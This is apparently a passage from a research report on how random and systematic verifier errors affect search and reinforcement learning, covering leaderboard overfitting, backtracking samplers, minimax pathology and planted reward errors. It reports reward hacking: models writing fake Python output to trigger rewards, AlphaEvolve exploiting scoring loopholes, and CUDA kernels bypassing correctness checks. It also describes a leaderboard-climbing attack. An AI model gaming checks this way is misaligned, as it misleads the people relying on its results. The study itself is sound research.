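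A sequential search can exploit this even more directly. In Blum and Hardt's experiment, the test set had 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which counted toward the public score. An attacker could start from any list, change one label at a time, and keep each change that raises the score. Each relevant change moves the score by 1/4,000, which would be visible because Kaggle rounded scores only to the fifth decimal place, so 12,000 changes would be enough for a perfect public score. The list would still be right half the time on the other 8,000 labels. The original error was an accident of sampling and favoured no recognisable kind of candidate. But once the test set is fixed, the error stays the same from one submission to the next, so a search that receives exact scores can exploit it step by step.

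An honest analyst can exploit random errors unintentionally. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who had 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples, and 10,000 attributes unrelated to the labels. The analyst kept an attribute only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. About 5% of the attributes, or 500, pass this test by luck. A simple vote of 500 of these attributes was right more than 63% of the time on both the training set and the held-out set, although no classifier could beat 50% on new data.

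The result follows from the selection. On the held-out set, the attributes that pass have an average correlation of about 0.015 with the label, so a vote of 500 of them has an expected lead of 0.015 × √500, or 0.34 standard deviations, and is right 63% of the time. The analyst checked every attribute against held-out data, but then tested the combination on the same data. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation and bootstrapping, two standard ways of reusing data, would not have prevented this.

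Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits how much the analyst learns about the held-out set. It compares each result on the training set with the result on the held-out set. If the two are close, it only confirms the training result. If they differ, it returns the held-out result with random noise added, and it stops answering after doing this a set number of times. The fresh noise helps because it hides the held-out set's fixed random errors, which a search could otherwise exploit. In the simulation, Thresholdout stopped the overfitting and still let the analyst find a good classifier when 20 of the attributes carried information.

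Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. They prove that with k submissions and n test labels, the leading score's error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whereas the attack can push Kaggle's error to order √(k/n). But the guarantee is weak for small test sets. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) estimates that an error of 0.01 would require a million labels, and notes that a participant can defeat the Ladder by opening a new account for each submission. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that works with one account. The attacker adds features to a model and keeps whichever one caused the last jump in the score. All ten features the researchers collected this way matched the leaderboard's labels by chance.

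Ordinary competitors may overfit much less. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a Kaggle competition on photo quality. They suggest that participants who check only whether a new entry clearly beats their previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule. An automated search that accepts every tiny improvement for thousands of rounds lacks this protection.

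### Small errors that add up

Some searches aim to sample from a target distribution instead of finding one best candidate. The target might be the distribution left after a language model writes many responses and the unacceptable ones are discarded. Sampling this way is too slow if acceptable responses are rare, so the search uses a verifier to estimate the value of each partial response, which is the probability that the model will finish it acceptably. At each step, the search chooses the next piece of text with probability proportional to the model's probability of writing that piece times the estimated value of the extended response. If the estimates are exact, this produces the target distribution.

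*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how slight errors in a verifier's estimates can ruin a search. In its Example 3.1, the generator writes H letters, each equally likely to be *a*, *b* or *c*, and a string is acceptable if it contains no *c*. Under the target distribution, all acceptable strings are equally likely. The verifier is exact except that it overrates every acceptable prefix ending in *a* by a factor of 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1, the search writes *a* with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of 50%.

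The excess of a's grows in proportion to H, but the natural variation in their number grows only in proportion to √H, so the distortion relative to that variation is of order ε√H. The last column below gives the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

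| Length H | Average excess of a's | Standard deviation of the number of a's | Distance from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 400 | 9.5 | 10 | 0.37 |
| 1,600 | 38 | 20 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 238 | 50 | 0.98 |

The verifier scores every new prefix, but these later scores don't correct the earlier ones. After the search writes an a, it compares only continuations of that a. These turn out to be worth less than the estimate for the prefix implied. That is evidence that the prefix was overrated, but a search that only moves forward can't act on it.

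The error in this example is systematic because it always favours a. Suppose instead that the verifier errs at random, overrating each acceptable prefix by 10% with probability one half, whatever its last letter. If the error is redrawn each time the verifier scores a prefix, a and b are equally likely to benefit at each step. Averaged over many runs, all strings of a's and b's of a given length then appear equally often, which is exactly the correct distribution.

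Frozen noise permanently favours one of the two letters, by 52.4% to 47.6%, at half of all branching points. Repeated runs therefore favour the same strings, and the distance from the target again grows in proportion to ε√H. At H = 400 the distance averages 0.26, compared with 0.37 for the systematic error. The systematic error changes the number of a's in the strings, but frozen noise hardly does, because it favours a about as often as b. Neither error produces an unacceptable string in this example, so neither harms a search that needs only one acceptable answer.

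The size of the errors matters less than whether the estimates are consistent with each other. Rohatgi and colleagues show that errors are not amplified if the estimates are the exact values for some slightly different goal. A verifier that is consistently wrong about the goal introduces its error only once, while estimates that contradict each other from step to step can add a little distortion at every step.

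A second example from the paper has no random errors. Each response is a string of H zeros and ones, and under the target distribution 73% of the digits are ones. The verifier scores each digit only after the search has written the next one. A search that only moves forward therefore gets no guidance and writes ones half the time. It could do better by going back, because the delayed score shows whether the previous digit was a good choice.

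### Backtracking at random

Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, adds one kind of move to this search: it can delete its last step. From a given partial response, VGB weighs its options as follows:

- The weight of deleting the last step is the estimated value of the current partial response.
- The weight of each continuation is the generator's probability of writing it times the estimated value of the result.

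VGB stays where it is half the time, a technical device that makes its long-run behaviour well defined. Otherwise it picks a move with probability proportional to these weights.

If the verifier overrates a partial response by 10%, the weights of entering it and of backing out both rise by 10%, and the two effects cancel exactly. Partial and complete responses form a tree, in which each link joins a response to a one-step extension. The link's weight is the generator's probability of writing the extension from scratch times the extension's estimated value. VGB chooses among the links at its current position in proportion to their weights. In the long run, such a random walk visits each position in proportion to the total weight of its links. A complete response has only one link, so VGB visits it in proportion to its probability under the generator times its final score. The estimates for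 partial responses don't affect these proportions. The walk generalises one that Sinclair and Jerrum introduced in 1989 for approximate counting and sampling.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove two guarantees. One assumes that the final check is exact and that every estimate for a partial response is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth. Under these assumptions, the distribution of VGB's complete responses can be made as close to the target as desired. The number of moves per run grows roughly as H²(1 + ε)⁴. A run may stop on an incomplete response, so the search may need on the order of H runs. If every estimate can be off by a factor of two, the bound on the number of moves is 16 times larger than with perfect estimates, but the output is just as accurate.

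The 1 + ε bound must hold for every partial response, which excludes some serious mistakes. If the verifier gives a value of zero to a partial response that could succeed, VGB never enters that branch, so the false rejection is still permanent. If the verifier gives a high value to a dead end, the exact final check keeps the output correct, but the walk may spend a very long time there.

The other guarantee assumes that the ratio of estimated to true value, and its inverse, average at most 1 + ε over the partial versions of responses from the target distribution. It doesn't require an exact final check or a bound on every estimate, but its result is weaker. For a share 1 − δ of target responses, VGB's probability of producing each one is at most 48H(1 + ε)²/δ times smaller than its target probability. For H = 20, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, that factor is about 11,600. This is still far better than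 a factor that doubles with every step, but the guarantee doesn't limit how often VGB returns a bad response.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can do well in general if a verifier's estimates are accurate only on average over the generator's ordinary output. Such a verifier can still misjudge the rare prefixes that lead to good answers.

VGB cannot converge to the target without an exact final check. It visits complete responses in proportion to their final scores, so if a blind spot in the final check gives a wrong response the same score as a correct one, VGB is equally likely to return either. Backtracking keeps errors from growing during the search but can't correct an error in the final score.

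Small-scale experiments support the theory. With trained verifiers, VGB came closer to the target than forward-only sampling on the a, b, c task, and its advantage grew with length. In another test, a language model completed strings of nested brackets from an unusual beginning. With the same number of calls to the model, no tested setting of two standard methods beat VGB on both accuracy and diversity.

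The results were more modest with Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a general-purpose language model. When the model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the target distribution of lengths better than forward-only sampling did (an error of 69.8 versus 92.2, a gap of about two standard errors). The two methods were about equal on the types of objects in the tests and the number of distinct tests. When the model had to write a sentence without the letter "e", GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences more coherent across a broad range of settings.

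VGB usually needed more computation to achieve these gains. The experiments also stopped each run at its first complete response, a shortcut that the proofs do not cover and that Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge can bias the output. The outputs tested were short.

### When deeper search decides worse

Chess programs traditionally choose moves by minimax search. The program looks a fixed number of moves ahead, scores the resulting positions with an evaluation function, and works backwards, assuming that it will choose the highest score on its own turns and that its opponent will choose the lowest. *Pathology in Single Agent Search* (2005) recounts that around 1980, Nau and Beal independently found that minimax amplified evaluation errors in their models, which they had built to explain why it reduces them.

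*An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) demonstrated the effect in a game that Judea Pearl devised to study search. The board is a grid in which each square independently contains a 1 with probability 0.382 and otherwise a 0. The players take turns cutting the board in half, one vertically and the other horizontally, and discarding one half. The player who makes the last cut wins if the remaining square contains a 1. The evaluation function counts the 1s on the remaining board.

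Nau calculated how often minimax picks the winning move when one of the two options wins and the other loses, so that a coin flip is right half the time. He then simulated a variant, the incremental game, with the same rules and evaluation function but a different way of filling the board. Each branch of the game tree receives +1 or −1 at random, and the final square is a 1 if the sum along the path to it is positive. Neighbouring positions therefore tend to be similarly strong. With 14 moves left to play, the results were:

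| Moves looked ahead | Correct choice, Pearl's game | Correct choice, incremental game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 58.0% | 92.2% |
| 10 | 54.2% | 97.3% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |

In Pearl's game, looking 12 moves ahead was no better than flipping a coin, although looking 13 ahead was enough to choose perfectly. Deeper searches made worse decisions even though they used more accurate scores. The evaluation function becomes much more accurate as the game nears its end, and with four moves left its scores identify the right move 90% of the time.

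Random errors can lead a search astray because minimax can amplify them. Suppose the evaluation function labels positions as wins or losses and makes rare, independent errors. If both of a player's options lose, one wrong label makes the position look like a win, so its error rate is twice that of its options. If the player has a winning option, one wrong label can make the position look like a loss only if there is no second winning option, which is true of 76% of the winning positions in Pearl's game. The error rate therefore grows by a factor of about 2 × 0.76 = 1.53 over two moves, and by a factor of about 8 over ten.

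Now suppose that neighbouring positions are alike and all four positions two moves ahead are losses for the program. Each label is still wrong 10% of the time. The opponent moves second and picks the lower of two scores, so a pair of positions looks like a win only if both labels are wrong, which happens 1% of the time. The program picks the better of two such pairs, so it is misled 2% of the time. If all four positions are wins, it is misled 3.6% of the time. In both cases, looking two moves ahead cuts the error well below 10%, because similar positions provide repeated checks of the same fact. Approximate sorting overcomes persistent comparison errors in much the same way.

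Similar true values among the positions help, provided the errors remain independent. If the evaluation function misjudges all four positions for a shared reason, minimax passes the mistake on unchanged. In Pearl's game the errors may be random, but neighbouring positions have unrelated true values, so a score for one is no evidence about another. This violates the assumption that additional checks bear on the same question.

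Later work supports Nau's explanation. In *Pathology in heuristic search*, Luštrek (2008) modeled nearby positions as dependent on each other in a way that corresponds to chess, and the effect disappeared. He also found that the effect is more likely when players have many options per move or when the evaluation function uses few distinct values. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) combined these factors into one account. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) reports that the 2010 study found the effect in some parts of chess and some variants of the board game Kalah, but concluded that it is not widespread in real games.

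Nguyen and Ramanujan looked for the same effect in Monte Carlo tree search, which averages the scores it finds below a move. In artificial games where every inferior move loses, they prove that more search can lead to worse decisions even with a perfect evaluation function. The proof requires the search to prefer rarely tried moves so strongly that it samples good and bad moves about equally often. Deep in the tree, winning positions are almost as common below a bad move as below a good one, so the two moves' average scores converge as the search goes deeper. Their experiments suggest that the problem also occurs in a range of less extreme cases. A failure of deep search is therefore not always evidence of verifier error.

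### The corrected claim

Later checks remove a random error if three conditions hold. The search must be able to reopen the affected decision, even if it was a rejection. The later check's error must be independent of the earlier one, so the check can't reuse data that the search has already used to choose its candidates. The later check must also provide evidence about whether the original decision was right. If any of these conditions fails, random errors can eliminate the correct path, inflate a worthless candidate's score, distort the mix of outputs, or make a deep search worse than a shallow one, even when the verifier has no blind spot.

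Random errors pull a search in a consistent direction only if related candidates share them, as they do on a fixed test set. Once shared, they act like a systematic blind spot. An ordinary blind spot affects related candidates in the same way from the start, and it remains even if the search can revisit every decision.

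## What do experiments show about the two kinds of error?

The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers add errors to an otherwise perfect verifier, because they then know whether each error is random or systematic. The main experiments of this type train a language model on the verifier's verdicts and don't involve search. Most experiments on search use real verifiers, which make both kinds of error, so they show how much damage the errors do in practice but don't directly show which kind causes it.

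### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues trained two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers exactly, so the researchers could add any errors they chose to its verdicts and still track each model's true accuracy. In each of 500 training steps, the model wrote four responses to each of 64 new problems. Training made a response more likely if its reward was above the average of the four responses to that problem, and less likely if it was below.

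The random errors flipped the verdict on 20% or 50% of the wrong responses, or on 20% or 50% of the correct ones. The systematic false acceptances let through every wrong response that contained a certain word, or that came within 10% or 100% of the right answer. The systematic false rejections turned down correct responses that used a common piece of formatting or, in another run, correct responses that lacked it. Both models started at an accuracy of roughly 20%. After training, they answered 500 new problems 16 times each:

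| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B, correct | OLMo3-7B, correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random, accepts 20% of wrong responses | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Random, accepts 50% of wrong responses | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random, rejects 20% of correct responses | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Random, rejects 50% of correct responses | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct responses with the formatting | 85.2% | 93.0% |
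| Rejects correct responses without the formatting | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the right one | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Qwen lost only 3.4 points when the verifier accepted half of all wrong responses at random. It lost 21 points when the verifier accepted wrong responses containing "Certainly", and nearly everything when the word was "python". Egashira and colleagues conclude that random errors and systematic false rejections mainly delay learning, whereas systematic false acceptances can make it stall or collapse. Their conclusion about random errors fits Qwen better than OLMo, which ended 13.5 points lower when the verifier rejected half of its correct responses at random.

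Training stalled quickly. When the verifier accepted near misses, its false acceptance rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. After that, nearly every response in a group of four earned the same reward, so the model could learn nothing from comparing them.

Systematic false rejections did less harm because they blocked one way of earning a reward but left others available. In an extreme version, the verifier rejected every correct response written in English, which at the start meant nearly all correct responses. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both models then learned the arithmetic, but with a delay.

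A verifier's error rate at the start of training predicted the outcome poorly. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, leaving only overestimates or only underestimates. This verifier made fewer errors at first, but training with it produced worse models, especially with OLMo. The models probably learned from the one-sided range to aim too high or too low.

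The overall pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a larger model, OLMo3-32B. All these runs used the same arithmetic task, and real verifiers are likely to have several interacting flaws instead of one planted rule.

### Why one trigger word did more damage than another

The verifier rewarded both trigger words equally, but they affected the models' answers differently. With "Certainly", the models opened with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. With "python", they wrote code that they could not run and made up its output instead of doing the arithmetic. One such response gave −33.054 for the sum above, which comes to 79.637.

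Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage. They first calculate how much better or worse each response is than the others in its group, using the true verdicts:

A*(y) = (true reward of y − group average) / group standard deviation.

The conditional advantage of a trigger t, written C(t), is the average of A*(y) over all responses that contain t. If two of four responses are correct, the group's average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct response has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. If every group were like this and 60% of the responses containing t were correct, C(t) would be 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

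To see how conditional advantage affects training, they collected three-word phrases from 10,240 responses to the training problems. They then ran about 60 training runs with OLMo, each with a different phrase as the trigger. About half of the phrases had a positive conditional advantage and half a negative one. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Responses containing it at first | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training | Learned behaviour |
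|---|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% | sound arithmetic that includes the phrase |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% | sound arithmetic that includes the phrase |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | sound arithmetic without the phrase |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | repeating the instructions without answering |

"Let me verify" and "reason step by" were about equally poor signs of a correct answer, but the phrase the model used more often at the start ruined it, while the other did no harm. Training reinforces a common phrase many times before the arithmetic improves. A rare phrase earns few mistaken rewards, and if it tends to accompany wrong answers, it fades as the model learns to give correct ones. The most dangerous blind spot is therefore one that the generator already triggers often and that tends to accompany wrong answers.

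Other runs confirm that a blind spot matters only if the generator can reach it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" in this task, so it learned as if the verifier were perfect. When the verifier instead accepted any response whose length fell in a certain range, learning was only delayed in most runs. Hitting the right length is hard, and the false acceptance rate in those runs stayed below 30%.

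Egashira and colleagues also tested unreliable triggers. When "python" worked only 80% of the time, learning was much slower but did not collapse completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. When the trigger worked 50% of the time, training was close to normal. The likely reason is that the model can earn reward either by using the trigger or by doing the arithmetic honestly. At the start, honest answers are right about 20% of the time, so a trigger that works 80% of the time earns reward much more often. A model that learns to add reliably is right 86% to 94% of the time, and the trigger then earns reward less often than honest answers.

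If that explanation is right, majority voting could make such a blind spot more dangerous. If a single run accepts responses containing a trigger 80% of the time, a majority of five independent runs would accept them 94% of the time, which is at least as high as the acceptance rate for honest arithmetic after training. Requiring all five runs to accept would cut the figure to 33%. The experiments didn't test either rule.

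### When random noise does lasting harm

Random errors are less harmless than the results for Qwen suggest. Gupta and Joshi collect several cases of lasting damage in their survey and compare them with a simple theory. If the verifier wrongly accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong responses and wrongly rejects a share ρ⁻ of correct ones, correct responses pass more often than wrong ones by

J = (1 − ρ⁻) − ρ⁺.

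When errors are random, J measures how much of the reward signal remains. The theory predicts that a model learns more slowly as J shrinks, learns nothing when J is zero, and gets worse when J is negative. Some results fit this well. When researchers flipped all the rewards on 40% of the questions, which leaves J at 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the flips.

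But in the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of the rewards flipped, even though J was 0.4. In a study of code generation, flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, whereas flipping whole groups of verdicts at rates of up to 15% lowered it by less than 2 points. In a third study, independent flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

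The study with the widest range of losses trained for a fixed number of passes over the data, penalised models for departing from their original behaviour, and put no cap on the size of each update. Restoring the cap in a short test recovered about 6 points. The penalty can make the damage permanent because noise weakens the reward but not the penalty. The reward and penalty then balance at a lower accuracy, and longer training may not close the gap.

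The direction of random errors also affects the results. In an experiment on code with J = 0.3, training with a verifier that mostly made false rejections led to a score of 16.0, while training with one that mostly made false acceptances led to 14.6. Training without verifier errors led to 20.8.

The survey also covers real verifiers with blind spots, whose effects varied widely. One language model judge accepted responses that contained only a typical opening phrase, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the model had learned to submit empty responses. The judge had the same flaw in all ten runs, so chance probably affected which runs exploited it. In a third case, gaps in the MBPP unit tests raised a model's reward during training by 8.4 points, but its accuracy on other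 tests changed by only 0.2 points. That model never learned to target the gaps, and the amount of wrongly rewarded code did not grow over 800 steps.

All of these results call for some caution because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that train a model use one from the Qwen family. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from entirely random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one suggestion is that the model had already seen many of the test problems. A Qwen model that improves despite a noisy verifier may therefore owe part of the improvement to something other than the verifier's remaining signal.

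### From training to search

These experiments change a model's weights, so a habit rewarded on one problem affects the model's responses to every other problem. A search at inference time usually leaves the weights alone and builds only on candidates for the current problem. In both cases, selection makes whatever the verifier accepts more common. The same factors should therefore matter in a search: how easily the generator reaches a trigger, how reliably the trigger works, and how much reward it earns compared with honest attempts.

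The mild effect of random errors in training may not carry over to search. Each model in the arithmetic experiment received 128,000 verdicts, so random errors largely averaged out, but a search on a single problem may rest on only a few dozen. False rejections are also more serious in some searches. A beam search permanently loses a path it wrongly rejects, while a model in training goes on to train on thousands of new problems after a mistaken rejection.

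However, a blind spot probably affects more problems in training than in search, because a model that has learned to write "python" does so on every problem, while each search has to find the trigger again.

Neither the training studies above nor the searches described below compare both kinds of error at the same rate in the same search. The arithmetic task would suit such a comparison well. A model with fixed weights could revise its answers over many rounds, with a verifier that accepts a random 10% of wrong answers each time it checks them. In a second set of runs, the verifier would accept every wrong answer containing a particular phrase that initially appears in 10% of wrong answers.

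An audit of SWE-bench Verified that Gupta and Joshi cite shows how repeated attempts can expose a verifier's flaws. An automated attacker tried to write patches that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks in a single attempt and on 28.5% when it could try repeatedly. But the attacker was looking for gaps in the tests, so these figures indicate how many gaps a search could reach, not how often a tool trying to fix the bug would pass the tests with a wrong patch.

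### Beam search with learned verifiers

Yu and colleagues tested how step-level beam search performs on GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset as the search gets larger. Their generators were fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and their verifiers were models of the same size. One type of verifier, an outcome value model, estimates the probability that a partial solution will lead to the right answer. The other, a process reward model, estimates whether the latest step is correct.

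The experiment compared beam search with repeated sampling, which draws complete solutions independently and uses no verifier along the way. It measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. Coverage does not reflect how hard it is to choose the correct solution at the end. Both methods produced the same number of finished solutions, although beam search considered eight times as many partial solutions at each step.

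With a single finished solution, beam search did better, by more than 20 points on GSM8K with a process reward model. With 32, it did worse in every setting. On GSM8K it fell behind by about 5 to 10 points, and on MATH by about 20 points with the value model and nearly 30 with the process reward model. A breakdown by difficulty for DeepSeekMath shows even larger losses on some problems:

| MATH problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
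|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, absent from training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The figures are percentage points of coverage gained or lost compared with repeated sampling. Beam search lost the most coverage on the harder problems, where a verifier's guidance should help most.

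Yu and colleagues then looked for the step where each failed search went wrong. They counted a partial solution as valid if the generator could complete it correctly at least once in 4 attempts on GSM8K or 16 on MATH. In searches that used the value model and kept 8 of 64 candidates, 77% to 89% of failures were selection failures, in which valid partial solutions were available but the verifier ranked them all too low to be kept. In the rest, the generator had produced no valid partial solution at some step.

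The study did not separate random from systematic ranking errors, but two of its results give some evidence about them. The first is that selection failures were most common when few of the candidates were valid. Random errors alone would produce that pattern. A verifier that ranked 64 candidates completely at random and kept 8 would discard every valid one 88% of the time if there were only one, 58% if there were four, 9% if there were sixteen, and 0.2% if there were 32. Failures with only one or two valid candidates could therefore come from either kind of error, but frequent failures with 32 would suggest errors that the candidates share.

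The other result is harder to explain by random errors. Instead of strictly keeping the highest-ranked candidates, Yu and colleagues selected candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores. In one version, a candidate with a score of 1 had only about 1.1 times the chance of a candidate with a score of 0. This nearly random selection kept a valid candidate more often than keeping the verifier's top eight did. The improvement was 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH, and 11.2 on the MATH problems at levels absent from training.

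A verifier should beat a nearly random choice if it has some ability to recognise valid solutions and its errors are independent, with the same spread on valid and invalid ones. It could do worse if its scores vary more among invalid solutions, as can happen in best-of-N sampling, or if related candidates share errors. With shared errors, one overrated partial solution can fill all eight places with its own continuations, while a nearly random choice would spread the places more widely. Shared errors seem the more natural explanation for a beam search, but the published results can't rule out the difference in spread.

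Random errors in the training labels may also have become systematic errors in the verifier. Yu and colleagues found noisy and missing labels in the dataset behind their process reward models, and they suspect this is one reason those models did worse. Even if a label is wrong by chance, a model that learns from it can repeat the mistake on every similar solution. All of the models were small by current standards, and the study did not test whether larger verifiers or more training data would reduce the losses.

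### Loopholes in AlphaEvolve's scoring code

First-hand accounts of evolutionary searches describe particular blind spots that the searches found. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, evolves computer programs. A language model rewrites some of the better-scoring programs, a script scores the new versions, and the highest scorers become the basis for the next round. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied it to 67 mathematical problems (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025), most of which asked for an object with some extreme property, such as the smallest set that meets certain conditions. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result in 23 cases and matched it in 36.

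Georgiev and colleagues also observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited flaws in the setup instead of solving the problem. Some of these flaws came from using a limited number of checks in place of a condition that must hold everywhere. Suppose a problem requires a function that is never negative, and the script checks it only at x = 0, 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1. The function −sin²(100πx) is zero at all those points and negative everywhere between them. If dipping below zero raises the score, the search can deepen the dips round by round without failing a check. The scoring script is deterministic, so running it again would give the same result.

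Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians involved, gives another example in a post reproduced in neonvagabond.xyz's *math discovery at scale*. The task was to find polygons in which every vertex is equally far from four other vertices. The first version of the script accepted distances that were only approximately equal. This left an obvious loophole, because points that nearly coincide are at almost the same distance from any other point. Tao describes AlphaEvolve as extremely good at finding such exploits, including degenerate solutions that score highly but don't solve the intended problem.

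Two features of the search make a loophole likely to spread once it is found. In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues used for most problems, each new program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction found so far. If that construction exploits a flaw, every later program starts from it. The search also tries far more constructions than there are language model calls, because one program can try millions in its allotted time.

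A score that gives partial credit for getting closer to a solution can improve a search, but if the script has a flaw, the same credit can lead the search toward that flaw. In a puzzle about cylinders that all touch each other, Georgiev and colleagues got better and faster results when the script scored the distances between the cylinders instead of counting how many touched.

These flaws did less damage than they might have in other fields because mathematicians can check a finished construction more strictly. For one construction, two other AI systems produced a proof and translated it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The mathematicians checked the proofs for some other constructions by hand. The accounts don't show how often a search finds a loophole, since they cover what people noticed while setting up the problems.

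### GPU programs that avoided the work

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, had the same problem with a stricter benchmark. In early 2025 it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combines language models with evolutionary search to write kernels, the small programs that run calculations on graphics processors. The company claimed that its kernels were 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code in PyTorch, a common machine learning library. Outside analysts could not reproduce the speed-ups. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company then acknowledged that its search had exploited a memory flaw in the scoring code, which let some kernels bypass the correctness check.

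The usual benchmark for such systems is KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks that involve writing faster versions of PyTorch operations. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a weakness of this kind in KernelBench's evaluation. The benchmark runs a correct reference kernel before the new kernel, so the new kernel can reuse the reference result instead of calculating its own. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision by the benchmark's creators, lists kernels that do nothing and pass by reusing memory, and others that contain real GPU code the program never calls. A kernel that does no work is also extremely fast, so it gets a very high score as well as a pass.

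KernelBench tests each kernel on random inputs, but new random inputs don't help if every input has the same answer. *Establishing Best Practices* gives the example of a function that converts a list of n numbers into probabilities and then averages them. The probabilities add up to 1, so their average is always 1/n. A kernel that ignores its input and returns 1/n passes every test, however many inputs the benchmark draws. Another function subtracts 2 from each number and replaces negative results with zero, so the answer is always zero if the random inputs lie between 0 and 1.

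The same benchmark accepted a kernel in which some threads may read results before others have finished writing them. If the kernel's output depends on timing, repeated runs could expose this fault, but they would never expose the fault in the kernel that returns 1/n.

In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), Lange, Sun and colleagues measured how much such flaws had inflated Sakana's results. They ran a new version of the search on 200 KernelBench tasks and found an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws. If one fifth of the tasks had such flaws, the average speed-up on those tasks would have been almost 10 times. Some kernels that exploited flaws appeared to be 50 to 120 times faster than PyTorch.

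One exploit could matter so much because the search reuses earlier kernels as examples. In each round, the language model receives up to five earlier kernels that passed the correctness check, ordered from slowest to fastest, and writes new ones. A kernel with a fake speed-up of 100 times would rank above any honest kernel that is twice as fast, so it would appear last, as the best example to follow, until the search found one that seemed even faster.

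Lange and colleagues built a stricter benchmark that tests kernels from different starting values and with different input sizes. Even on this benchmark, when the search optimised for one input size, kernels for two simple operations lost part of their advantage on other sizes. Kernels for a more complex neural network block kept their advantage.

Their search also used unreliable verifiers successfully. Language models predicted whether each proposed kernel would compile, use memory correctly and give accurate results. These predictions were right only 73% to 82% of the time in tests on small sets of kernels, but filtering proposals this way raised the share of valid kernels from 55–70% to 80–85% for one class of operations. In each round, the search wrote eight kernels and ran the four most promising ones on real hardware. A broken kernel that the language models accepted wasted one hardware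 test, and a good one that they rejected was only one of many proposals. The language models' errors therefore did little harm, whatever their kind, because kernels still had to pass a separate hardware test with different weaknesses.

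## How can one tell which kind of error a verifier makes?

Three tests help show which kind of error a verifier makes: running it again on the same candidates, changing the candidates slightly, and measuring errors on the search's own outputs. A single false acceptance rate from a fixed test set isn't enough, because fresh noise, frozen noise and a blind spot can all produce the same average. That rate also describes only the candidates in the set, whereas a search keeps changing what the verifier has to judge. All three tests use candidates already known to be wrong, so they need a better standard than the verifier, such as a much larger test suite or an expert who checks the answers by hand.

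### Running the verifier again

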